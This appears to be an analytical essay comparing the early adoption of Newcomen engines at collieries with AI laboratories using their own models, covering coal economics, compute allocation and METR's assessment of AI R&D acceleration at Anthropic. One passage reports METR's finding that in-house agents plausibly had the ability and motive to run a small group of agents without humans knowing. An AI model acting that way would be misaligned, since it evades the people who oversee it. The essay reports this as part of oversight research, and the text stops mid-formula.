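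The published study's earlier start matters because rents from before 1712 would avoid the first of these problems. But it concludes that output could have expanded at any time before 1760. Coalowners had the Newcomen engine in 1750 but not in 1705, so we can't tell from this whether output could have expanded without engines.

### How much more productive mines became

Clark and Jacks also compared the price of coal with the prices of a mine's inputs, including labour, timber, iron, fodder and capital. If input prices rise by 20 per cent and the price of coal rises by only 10, the mine must be getting more coal from the same inputs. On this measure, productivity in north-eastern mining rose by only about 10 per cent between the 1760s and the 1860s, or 0.1 per cent a year. They put productivity growth at 0.9 per cent a year in iron and steel and 3.1 per cent in cotton textiles, a rate that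 would multiply productivity about 21 times over a century.

Clark and Jacks found only 38 scattered figures for the pay of hewers, the men who cut the coal, and used farm wages to fill the gaps. A more serious problem is that their calculation treats the seams of the 1860s as no harder to work than those of the 1740s. They justify this by the low rents, but call the result a lower bound. If a pit became twice as deep while a better engine halved the cost of lifting water each foot, its pumping bill would stay the same and the calculation would show no improvement. The Soft Machines blog post *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* suggests that technical progress and the exhaustion of easy seams may have offset each other in this way.

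### The case that engines held prices down

Flinn, whom Clark and Jacks quote, thought steady coal prices were evidence of "an unceasing flow of technical advances", whose importance historians had underrated. In his view, keeping prices steady while miners dug deeper was a considerable achievement, and pumping contributed to it.

The historian E. A. Wrigley gives the engine a similar role. Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* summarises his argument that flooding kept mines from going below 50 metres until the Newcomen engine allowed deeper shafts and substantially increased the supply of coal. The engines at Farnacres and Griff were to pump from close to that depth. But 50 metres can't have been a fixed limit, because the amount of water mattered as well as the depth.

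Coal output was also growing quickly long before engines. Warde, in *The rise of coal*, describes growth of well over 1 per cent a year from the late sixteenth century, and possibly 3 per cent under James I. Coal overtook firewood as a source of heat in the 1660s and 1670s. He argues that British seams generally lay close to the surface and that drainage became a major difficulty only in the eighteenth century. This is compatible with Flinn's argument, since growth may have needed engines only once the shallow coal was gone. At Gateshead and Whickham, output was already falling between 1696 and 1710.

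Leases from the same district before and after its first engines would help decide between the two views. If engines made deep coal much cheaper to reach, rents on nearby shallow seams should have dropped, because their owners had new competitors. If deep coal had never been much more expensive, rents should hardly have changed. Colliery accounts that gave each pit's depth, water and pumping costs would be even better, because historians could use them to estimate what draining the pits of 1760 would have cost with the horses and waterwheels of 1700.

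### Carriage, taxes and the London price

Most of the price Londoners paid for coal came from costs other than mining. In the 1690s a ton cost about 4s. 4d. at the riverside in the north-east and 19s. 10d. in London. An invention that halved the riverside price would have made London coal only about 11 per cent cheaper.

These prices come from Allen (2023), in *The Transportation Revolution and the English Coal Industry, 1695–1842*. He collected prices from towns across England, 72 of them in the main source for about 1695 and 49 for about 1795, and worked out how far coal had travelled to each by sea, river, canal and road. Coal for Cambridge, for example, went 330 kilometres by sea and 73.5 by river. He then estimated which charges per kilometre for each kind of transport best explained the prices. The remainder was the price where the coal started its journey, plus any taxes or monopoly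 profit.

| North-eastern coal, per ton | About 1695 | About 1795 | 1842 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the mine | 2s. 9d. to 3s. 10d. | 4s. 10d. | 5s. 2d. |
| At the riverside, bound for London | 3s. 10d. | 8s. | 11s. 9d. |
| Extra cost of London taxes | none visible | about 7s. | none |

The 1695 figure is a range because the difference between mine and riverside prices was too small to be statistically reliable. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the price at the mine may have changed less than it appears. They show no dramatic fall in that price during the century when collieries adopted the engine.

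Allen accepts that productivity grew little in mining itself, but he finds that it grew substantially in every kind of coal transport. Clark and Jacks, in their draft, likewise attribute the fall in London prices to cheaper transport and lower taxes. In 1860s prices, a ton of the best coal cost Londoners 36s. in the 1740s and 21s. in the 1860s. Parliament raised the duty on coal many times after 1698 and abolished it only in 1831, long after the Newcomen engine had spread.

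In 1770, north-eastern mine owners formed a cartel to limit sales to London. Clark and Jacks say that attempts to restrict output generally failed, but Allen's figures suggest otherwise, since by 1795 coal bound for London cost over 3s. a ton more at the riverside than at the mine. If he is right, mine owners could have kept any savings from better pumping instead of passing them on to Londoners. The cartel may also have made engine fuel cheaper for its members, because a colliery that had reached its sales limit could burn more coal without losing a sale in London.

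Coal did become much more expensive at one important source. At Coalbrookdale in Shropshire, it cost 3s. a ton in 1695, among the lowest prices in England, but 12s. in 1842, the highest in Allen's comparison. Inflation can explain only part of this fourfold rise. The mines may have been running out of easily dug coal, as Flinn's argument would suggest, or competition among local ironworks may have raised the price.

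### How much coal the engines burned

By 1800 steam engines were burning about a tenth of England's coal, according to an estimate that Soft Machines takes from the energy writer Vaclav Smil, who was quoting someone else. The figure is third-hand and needs checking. Allen gives British output as 0.23 million tons in the 1560s and 31.5 million in 1831. If output grew at a constant rate between those dates, it was about 18 million tons in 1800. If it grew from the 1560s at the 1.7 per cent a year that Soft Machines derives from Wrigley's estimates, it was about 12 million.

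A tenth of that is 1.2 to 1.8 million tons. At the average fuel rate of 1769, that much coal would have kept 500 to 800 engines of 20 horsepower running day and night. Builders put up about 1,100 Newcomen and Watt engines between 1775 and 1800, and some older ones were still at work. Watt's engines burned less coal, and many engines stood idle for part of the day, so a tenth seems about right.

This figure includes engines at mills, breweries and metal mines, so colliery engines burned less than a tenth of the coal. Most coal went to heat homes, burn lime, and make salt, beer, bricks, glass and iron. Soft Machines therefore describes the Newcomen engine as more a result of the growing demand for coal than a cause of it.

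### How strong the effect could be

Suppose mining a ton of coal takes labour and materials costing *k*, and the colliery burns a fraction *s* of a ton to do it. If the price *p* just covers both, then

p = k + sp, so p = k ÷ (1 − s)

Coal for pumping and for miners' hearths came to about 6 per cent of colliery costs. With *s* at 6 per cent, a saving of 1s. on labour and materials would reduce the price by about 1s. 0¾d. The extra three farthings comes from cheaper fuel for the colliery's own use. At Griff in 1728–29, where the engines burned 14.8 per cent of output, the same saving would have reduced the price by about 1s. 2d., if all that coal was saleable. If the engine burned unsaleable slack, there was no extra benefit, because the fuel already cost nothing. The effect was therefore weakest at collieries that burned slack, where, on the usual explanation, the engine was most attractive.

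Where horses could do the pumping, its cost was also too small a part of the price of coal for an engine to lower that price much. On the earlier assumptions for Farnacres, an engine burning free slack would have saved Liddell £71 a year. That is less than a penny a ton on the roughly 19,500 tons he hoped to sell, at a price of 2s. 11d. a ton. If the water had been 250 feet down and he had paid no licence, the saving would have been about 5d. a ton, or 14 per cent of the price. Repairs and the engineman's wages would have reduced both savings.

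An engine was worth more to an owner who could not find or afford enough horses, because without it he might have had no coal to sell. But opening one more pit did not necessarily lower the price of coal. In 1770, according to Clark and Jacks, 31 collieries were selling coal to London through the Tyne, while the Grand Allies were paying to keep another 11 out of production. With that much spare capacity, the loss of one flooded colliery would hardly have changed the price. Losing every colliery that depended on an engine could have raised it a great deal, but how much depends on what the remaining coal would have cost to mine, and Flinn disagrees with Clark and Jacks about that cost.

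## How far AI laboratories are the first users of their own systems

AI laboratories get their new models before anyone else and use them to help build the next ones. Their staff probably also use them more heavily than most outsiders do, though the published figures are inconclusive. The laboratories give their models some work that outsiders don't, above all the training of large new models, mostly because few outsiders have such work. These three claims need separate evidence, because a laboratory could be the first to use a model without using it the most or using it for different work.

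A model here is a program that a laboratory trains on a vast amount of text and other data, using a great deal of compute (processing capacity, bought or rented). An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, with tools such as a code editor. Most of the detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, a San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, and comes from the company itself and from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the laboratories, though they give it free use of their models.

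### Models at work before their release

In October 2026, Anthropic's staff were using at least one model that customers could not yet buy. A METR team had spent eleven weeks between August and October studying the company's internal data, and by the end of that time Anthropic had three unreleased models. It had finished training the first in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes all three as better than any model the public had seen. In October, staff who were already working with the most capable one answered informal polls about how much it helped them.

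Other laboratories also use agents in their own work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR drew on unpublished information about how the companies used these models, and concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to set up a small group of agents that ran without humans knowing. That conclusion does not show how much of the agents' work ran on unreleased models.

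A laboratory can hold a model for months before releasing it. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026. This doesn't prove that staff were using it in the meantime, but a rule that Anthropic announced on 30 November suggests that they normally start using new models quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) promised that after training any model more capable than the best so far, the company would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Anthropic would hardly need this rule if it usually waited longer than 14 days anyway.

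Critics think the rule will change little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, on every leading laboratory. If a laboratory released a model during that wait, customers could use it for AI research before the laboratory did. For now, Anthropic is more likely to use its new frontier models for AI research before customers do, because it has also paused their general release (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

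Laboratories are the first users of their own models, but their advantage over outsiders probably lasts months rather than years. Amodei estimates that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic keeps a model to itself for four months, its customers may be able to buy an equally good model from a rival before Anthropic's comes out.

### Shares of code and research

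In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, or accepted into its shared programs, in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share doesn't measure how much time Claude saved, because people still had to decide what to build and whether the result was any good. A model may also write twenty lines where an engineer would have written ten.

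Anthropic later published a measure that covers research as well as programming. By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, with people supervising, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to rate the work, so part of the rise could come from lenient ratings of what counts as leading. The measure also doesn't show how important the work was. If Claude leads the easier quarter of the research, it may be responsible for much less than a quarter of the progress.

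thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this series, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and is plausibly close to doing all of it by the end of that year. A curve fitted to the start of a rise can give almost any forecast, as with the one for Newcomen engines in Lancashire.

### Use outside the laboratories

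Far more people use AI outside the laboratories than inside them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, claims 1.2 billion weekly users. Firms have been slower to take it up. In the US Census Bureau's survey, 22 per cent used AI in 2026, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. These counts don't measure how heavily anyone uses it. Somebody who asks one question a week counts the same as an engineer who keeps several agents running all day.

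It is also fairer to compare an AI laboratory with people who do similar work elsewhere than with the average American firm, which may be a restaurant or a plumbing business. *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a study in which Anthropic classified 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Some were ordinary conversations with Claude, and 78,000 were in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

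| Field | Share of the world's researchers | Share of Claude Code research sessions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 1.2% | 15.2% | 12.7 |
| Computer science | 4.3% | 32.7% | 7.6 |

AI researchers thus appear in Claude Code nearly thirteen times as often as would be expected from their numbers. Heavy use seems to come with the occupation, and AI laboratories employ many people in it. The comparison is rough because a session may last anywhere from a minute to an afternoon, and researchers who use a rival's tool instead aren't counted.

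To show that laboratories use AI more intensively than comparable outsiders, we would need to know how much compute their agents use per researcher. METR had access to something close to this, Anthropic's spending on agents over time. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, says the companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users, but this sounds more like a figure of speech than a measurement.

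Anthropic's researchers very likely use Claude more than researchers elsewhere, because they have better models and don't pay a customer's price for the compute. But this is an inference from their circumstances, and nobody outside the company can yet check it against their actual usage.

### Work that outsiders do not give their models

Outside researchers mostly give Claude routine parts of their work. In Anthropic's study, data analysis accounted for 48.1 per cent of the research sessions in Claude Code. Coming up with ideas and hypotheses accounted for only 2.1 per cent, although researchers spend 7.1 per cent of their working time on it. In ordinary conversations with Claude, it accounted for 4.2 per cent. Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, mainly in the life and health sciences, and got similar answers.

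The division of labour inside Anthropic seems closer to this than one might infer from the 26 per cent figure. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. According to KSL, METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", early results which implied that this could soon change.

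OpenAI has made a stronger claim. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, it announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction and with people setting the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), by the news site Help Net Security, reports that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. These tasks are also much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition.

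Independent researchers have tried giving agents a whole AI research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not simply have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome.

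Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge an AI's answers to their own questions harshly. The agents also ran on a weaker model than Anthropic's staff were using by October, and any outside test will have this problem as long as laboratories get the newest models first. Even so, the result agrees with what METR heard inside Anthropic. Agents could write the code and run the experiments, but they needed people to turn this work into research that a specialist would accept.

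People inside and outside AI laboratories use models for much the same kinds of task: writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. But only a laboratory can use a model to help train its successor, because outsiders lack the training code, the data and enough compute.

### Has internal use made progress faster?

Anthropic scores its models on an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks. The index is the company's own version of one by the research organisation Epoch AI. METR found that the scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

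The estimate depends on the models and methods used. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure was higher than the one in Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) lists several results that METR got by varying the analysis.

| Estimate of Anthropic's pace | Multiple of the earlier pace |
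|---|---|
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 report | 1.7 |
| METR, same index with unreleased models | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other laboratories' models included | 1.4 |
| METR, range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

So progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, but it is uncertain by how much, and the lowest of these figures is close to no change. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and a model can improve quickly at these without improving as much at work where success is harder to define.

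METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster than before, so compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Rodriguez explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI now causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

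If Anthropic's present pace of progress is twice the earlier one, and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the earlier one. AI has therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the present pace is only 1.3 times the earlier one, AI has made progress about 1.2 times as fast, and if it is three times, a little over twice as fast. These calculations assume that AI contributed nothing to the earlier pace, which can't be quite right, and they treat the 80 per cent as exact.

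Another possible explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI found that AI progress in general had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, whose scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, so the shift to them could explain part of the difference between the two periods. METR also lists reasons why Anthropic's early pace may have been unusually low, which could lead it to overestimate the acceleration.

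In the October polls, Anthropic's staff reported on average that they were about twelve times as productive with the best internal model as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

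Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of an earlier METR experiment that gives another reason for doubt. In early 2025, sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had cut the time they took by 20 per cent, when it had in fact increased it by 19 per cent. Models have improved too much since then for the experiment to show whether AI saves time today, but it does show that people can be very wrong about how AI affects their speed.

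Staff could be right about the twelvefold gain even if the company's pace only doubled. Suppose AI lets people do 55 per cent of the work in a twelfth of the time and makes no difference to the rest. All the work then takes 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12, or about half as long as before. However fast AI gets at its part, the company could never work much more than twice as fast until AI also took over some of the other 45 per cent. It therefore matters whether the remaining work is something AI can do, such as more programming, or something it can't speed up, such as waiting for a long experiment to finish.

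### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that one way to reach it is for the pace of AI progress to double, so that one year brings two years' progress at the baseline pace. The baseline is the pace the company would expect without much help from AI, checked against the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help. AI must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

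Anthropic changed its view of this threshold within three months:

- In its August risk report, it judged that its research had sped up by less than a factor of 2.
- In September, in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, it found no sustained doubling of its pace. According to thezvi, it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.
- On 2 November, in a revised prospectus for investors, it warned that it might reach the threshold imminently.
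- On 10 November, it announced in a further revision that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and not because of what it had seen from current ones.

METR had already questioned the August judgement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the line by 15 July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report. The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the line by then.

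The November announcement is harder to assess because it depends on forecasts that Anthropic has not published. The company didn't say which future models it meant or how much it expected them to speed up its research. There is good reason not to wait for firm evidence, since a benchmark score reflects research from months earlier. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

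Anthropic also has commercial reasons for what it tells the public. It was preparing to sell shares when METR visited, and they began trading on 19 November. Investors might welcome news that its research was speeding up, while regulators might not. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

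### Does the acceleration feed itself?

If better models speed up research, the research produces better models sooner, which speed it up further. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement, although many reserve the term for a model that builds its successor with no human help. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as "seeing all these early signs" of it in September, but gives no figures from Google to support him. Amodei doesn't think today's models can build their successors alone, though he expects they may be able to soon.

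AI can speed up research without the process sustaining itself, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose one generation of models takes twelve months to develop and makes research 1.3 times as fast, but the next improvement of the same size takes 1.5 times as much work. The next generation will then take 12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.3 months, or nearly fourteen. That is less than the eighteen months it would have taken without AI, but progress is still slowing down. If the models had made research 1.8 times as fast, the next generation would have taken only ten months, and if that pattern continued, each generation would arrive sooner than the one before.

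Cunningham and colleagues studied this feedback in September 2026 and found that it was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Their finding is compatible with METR's, because Anthropic could have doubled its pace once by using AI throughout the company, without each new model adding another gain of the same size. A colliery similarly gained once by replacing its horses. It would take several more generations of models to tell a single jump from a continuing acceleration, and METR's comparison covers only one year since the change.

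METR thinks there is a significant risk that the pace will increase further. It saw no sign that Anthropic would run short of compute, data or ideas for better training methods within the next twelve months. But METR's understanding of these limits changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it is not confident that it found them all.

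## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

AI laboratories are the first users of their own models, much as collieries were the first big users of Newcomen engines, but probably for a different reason. A colliery could burn small coal that nobody would buy. Laboratories run their models on compute that customers and rivals want, and they keep most of it because they expect their research to be worth more. In that respect a laboratory is more like a Cornish copper mine, which burned expensive coal to reach valuable ore.

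### The argument in steps

The argument from collieries to laboratories runs like this:

1. Newcomen engines took hold first at collieries because their main input, coal, was cheap there.
2. The main input of an AI model is compute, and compute is cheap for the laboratories that develop models.
3. A costly, imperfect machine takes hold first where its main input is cheapest.
4. So AI takes hold first in AI laboratories.

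We could accept the conclusion without this argument, because laboratories get new models months before their customers do. The argument adds an explanation, which is that laboratories use AI so heavily because their compute is cheap. If that is right, other people should follow as compute gets cheaper, but a fall in price might change little if the reason is early access or staff who can program.

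The evidence from the coalfields only partly supports the claim that engines spread there because fuel was cheap. While the patent was in force, cheap fuel could determine whether a shallow pit installed an engine. But mines also adopted engines because they had deep water to drain, because streams for water power were scarce, and because licence fees ended in 1733.

### Earlier uses of the comparison

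Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, compared AI with Newcomen's engine in *Deep Learning, Pachinko, and James Watt* (2016), soon after the program AlphaGo beat the European champion at Go. He likened data to coal. AlphaGo had played more games than anyone could in a lifetime, and other AI systems of the time also needed far more examples than a person does. Internet companies could use such wasteful methods because they had enormous amounts of data. Medicine resembled the tin mines, since there would never be enough patients with a rare disease to train a system that way.

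Lawrence wanted a method that learns more from less data, which he saw as the equivalent of Watt's separate condenser. He compared a neural network to a pachinko machine, in which a ball falls through rows of pins. Training moves the pins until each ball lands in the right slot, which takes many balls. His alternative treats the ball's path as uncertain and arranges the pins so that many possible paths end in the right slot. The two methods give the same result with very large amounts of data, but his should do better with little data.

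Some areas of medicine had plenty of data. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, describe a 2017 study in which a network trained on 129,000 pictures of skin lesions did slightly better than 21 dermatologists at spotting cancers. Lawrence's point about rare diseases is harder to dismiss. But much of the progress since 2016 has come from training on even more data, which gave models enough general knowledge to learn a specialised task from few examples. Fields with little data, the tin mines in Lawrence's comparison, benefited from the data-rich fields, his coalfields, before anyone built them models that needed less data overall.

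In his newsletter, The Roots of Progress (2024), Jason Crawford guessed that the move to AI would take decades, as the move to steam did. Steam engines took more than fifty years to spread widely in factories and about a hundred to power ships and trains. Builders first had to make engines that burned less fuel, weighed less and could turn a shaft. Farms had to wait for a different machine, the petrol tractor. Railways increased the number of horses for a time, because horses were needed to carry goods from the station.

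He may be right about how long other industries will take to reorganise. But one of his reasons was that AI in 2024 had little memory and could hardly plan. Two years later, laboratories were giving agents tasks that lasted several hours, whereas it took more than fifty years for the Newcomen engine to be improved with a separate condenser.

Fang and his co-authors reject the comparison with steam. They think AI is more like writing or printing, because it works on knowledge and spreads over networks almost at once. In their model, AI multiplies a person's mental capacity by η_C and the effect of their effort by η_E, so output rises by a factor of

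η_C^α × η_E^γ

where α and γ are the weights of capacity and effort in producing the output. If AI doubled both and each had a weight of one third, output would rise by about 59 per cent. The formula has no term for the price of compute, so it can't predict who will use AI first. Their point about networks does matter here, though, because it removes the advantage of being at the pithead.

### Who plays the colliery?

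| Role | Newcomen engine | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the main input | The colliery | Mostly cloud and data-centre companies |
| Builds the machine | Newcomen, licensed builders and foundries | The laboratory |
| Uses it first | The colliery | The laboratory |
| Main product for sale | Coal | Use of the model |

Unlike a colliery, which bought its engine and owned its fuel, an AI laboratory builds its model and usually rents its compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI owned no significant amount of compute in 2024. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic while also selling it compute and reselling Claude.

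Coalbrookdale, the Shropshire ironworks, is a closer match for an AI laboratory because it both made engines and used one. *The Triumvirate*, an essay on coal, iron and steam, says the works began making engine parts for Warwickshire collieries in the late 1710s and was casting whole cylinders by 1722. It sold ten cylinders by the end of the decade, but did not install its own engine until the early 1740s, when it used one to pump water back upstream and keep the furnace going through the summer. Coalbrookdale had cheap coal nearby, yet it sold engine parts for about twenty years before it used an engine itself.

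If cheap input decided who used AI most, the owners of data centres should use it more than the laboratories that rent from them. Epoch AI finds that the top laboratories do not use much of the world's AI compute. Yet SpaceX, which has its own model, Grok, and its own very large data centres, known as Colossus, chose to sell some of its capacity. Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which the company says Anthropic will pay it $1.25 billion a month for that share. Google comes closest to a colliery that also builds engines, since it designs chips, runs data centres and trains its own models, but it too sells compute to Anthropic.

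The comparison also fails on transport costs. Coal cost more in Coventry than at Griff because somebody had to cart it there, and bargaining could not remove that cost. Sending a model's answers across the world costs almost nothing, so if a laboratory's own staff get AI more cheaply than its customers do, the difference is mostly the seller's margin, which competition could reduce at any time.

### Compute at cost price

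That margin is large. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion, nearly seven times the $2.38 billion it spent on compute to serve paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

A laboratory's researchers can use AI on a scale that would be expensive for outsiders. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside programmers (IT Masters Mag's *OpenAI gasta $7,000 dólares al día por investigador en tokens*). If OpenAI's costs were the same fraction of its prices as Anthropic's, the compute would have cost it about $88 a day. Customers pay the full price. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped staff spending, and that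 the consultancy Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks.

So far, a laboratory using its own AI resembles a colliery burning its own coal at the pithead. But the rental price of compute may differ from the value the laboratory gives up by using it, just as a colliery's fuel could cost more than its books showed.

| Situation | What $600 of use at list price costs the laboratory |
|---|---|
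| A customer is waiting for the same compute | Up to $600 in lost sales |
| The laboratory can rent more at its usual cost | About $88 |
| The chips would otherwise stand idle | Next to nothing |

Anthropic seems to be mostly in the position in the top row. Its prospectus calls compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says customer demand exceeds what is available. Other evidence points to a general shortage. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 on new capacity while customers were still asking for more.

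A laboratory cannot always choose whether to use compute for customers or for research. Cloud partners run some of the compute that serves customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that a laboratory may be unable to move that compute to research. Resellers also take a cut of some sales, so giving up $600 of sales would cost the laboratory somewhat less than $600.

### How laboratories divide their compute

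Laboratories keep most of their compute for themselves even when customers want more. The next table combines figures from Anthropic's prospectus with figures Epoch AI took from press reports for OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025.

| Laboratory and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving customers | Share serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 31% |
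| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.20 billion or more | $1.02 billion | 44% at most |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $5.93 billion or more | $2.38 billion | 27% at most |

The two half-year rows exclude the cost of free access to Claude, which was at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. The OpenAI total is approximate because it includes $1 billion of research compute whose cost the company spread over several years.

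If Anthropic had moved a tenth of its research and internal compute to paying customers in the first half of 2026 and earned the usual amount on it, it would have taken in about $4 billion more. It made an operating loss of $693 million in that half-year. A company that regarded this compute as cheap leftovers would have sold it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as a business plan centered on recursive self-improvement, in which Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. On that reading, Anthropic uses so much compute on research because of what the research might be worth.

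These figures cover much more than staff using Claude, including training new models and running experiments, and Anthropic has not published a breakdown. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI. Agents may have used only a small part of the total at first, but their share is probably rising. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow 64-fold in six months. The capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, or just over twofold in six months. Either the researchers' use will soon grow more slowly, or it will take compute from something else.

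### Idle and second-rate chips

Idle chips are a closer match for slack than compute at cost price is. In one way, a lab gives up even less by using them, because unused chip time, unlike slack, can't be kept for a later buyer.

Laboratories' chips probably sit idle for a good deal of time. Epoch AI explains that research leaves them waiting between experiments, after failed jobs and while people look for errors. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that rapid growth had made Claude less reliable for many users, "especially during peak hours", which suggests that some capacity was unused at other times. An agent can work at night, so a laboratory could give it those hours without turning a customer away. No laboratory has published how many such hours it has. If a laboratory could sell those hours to customers at a discount, using them for its own agent would mean giving up that revenue.

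The coal at Farnacres was too poor for London but good enough for the salt pans, and inferior chips have found a buyer too. Colossus 1, the older of SpaceX's two centres, contains several generations of chip. This makes it awkward for training, because the chips must finish each step together and the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the company's AI business has moved all its main training to Colossus 2. Anthropic took capacity at both sites and uses the older one for inference, or running finished models.

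This could change if laboratories have ordered too much compute. Anthropic has to book capacity years ahead, before it knows what customers will want (The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026)). By November its purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, came to $900.9 billion (Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026)). If sales fell well short of its plans and other laboratories also had too much compute, Anthropic would be paying for chips that nobody else wanted. Its researchers could then use them at almost no further cost.

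### People who can check the work

A laboratory also has many people who can tell when a model is wrong. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers have to check AI-written code line by line, because the AI too often invents something that does not work. How long this checking takes largely determines whether AI is worth using.

Suppose a task takes *h* hours by hand, checking the AI's attempt takes *c* hours, and the attempt is right with probability *q*. If a person has to redo every failed attempt from the beginning, the expected time with AI is

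c + (1 − q)h

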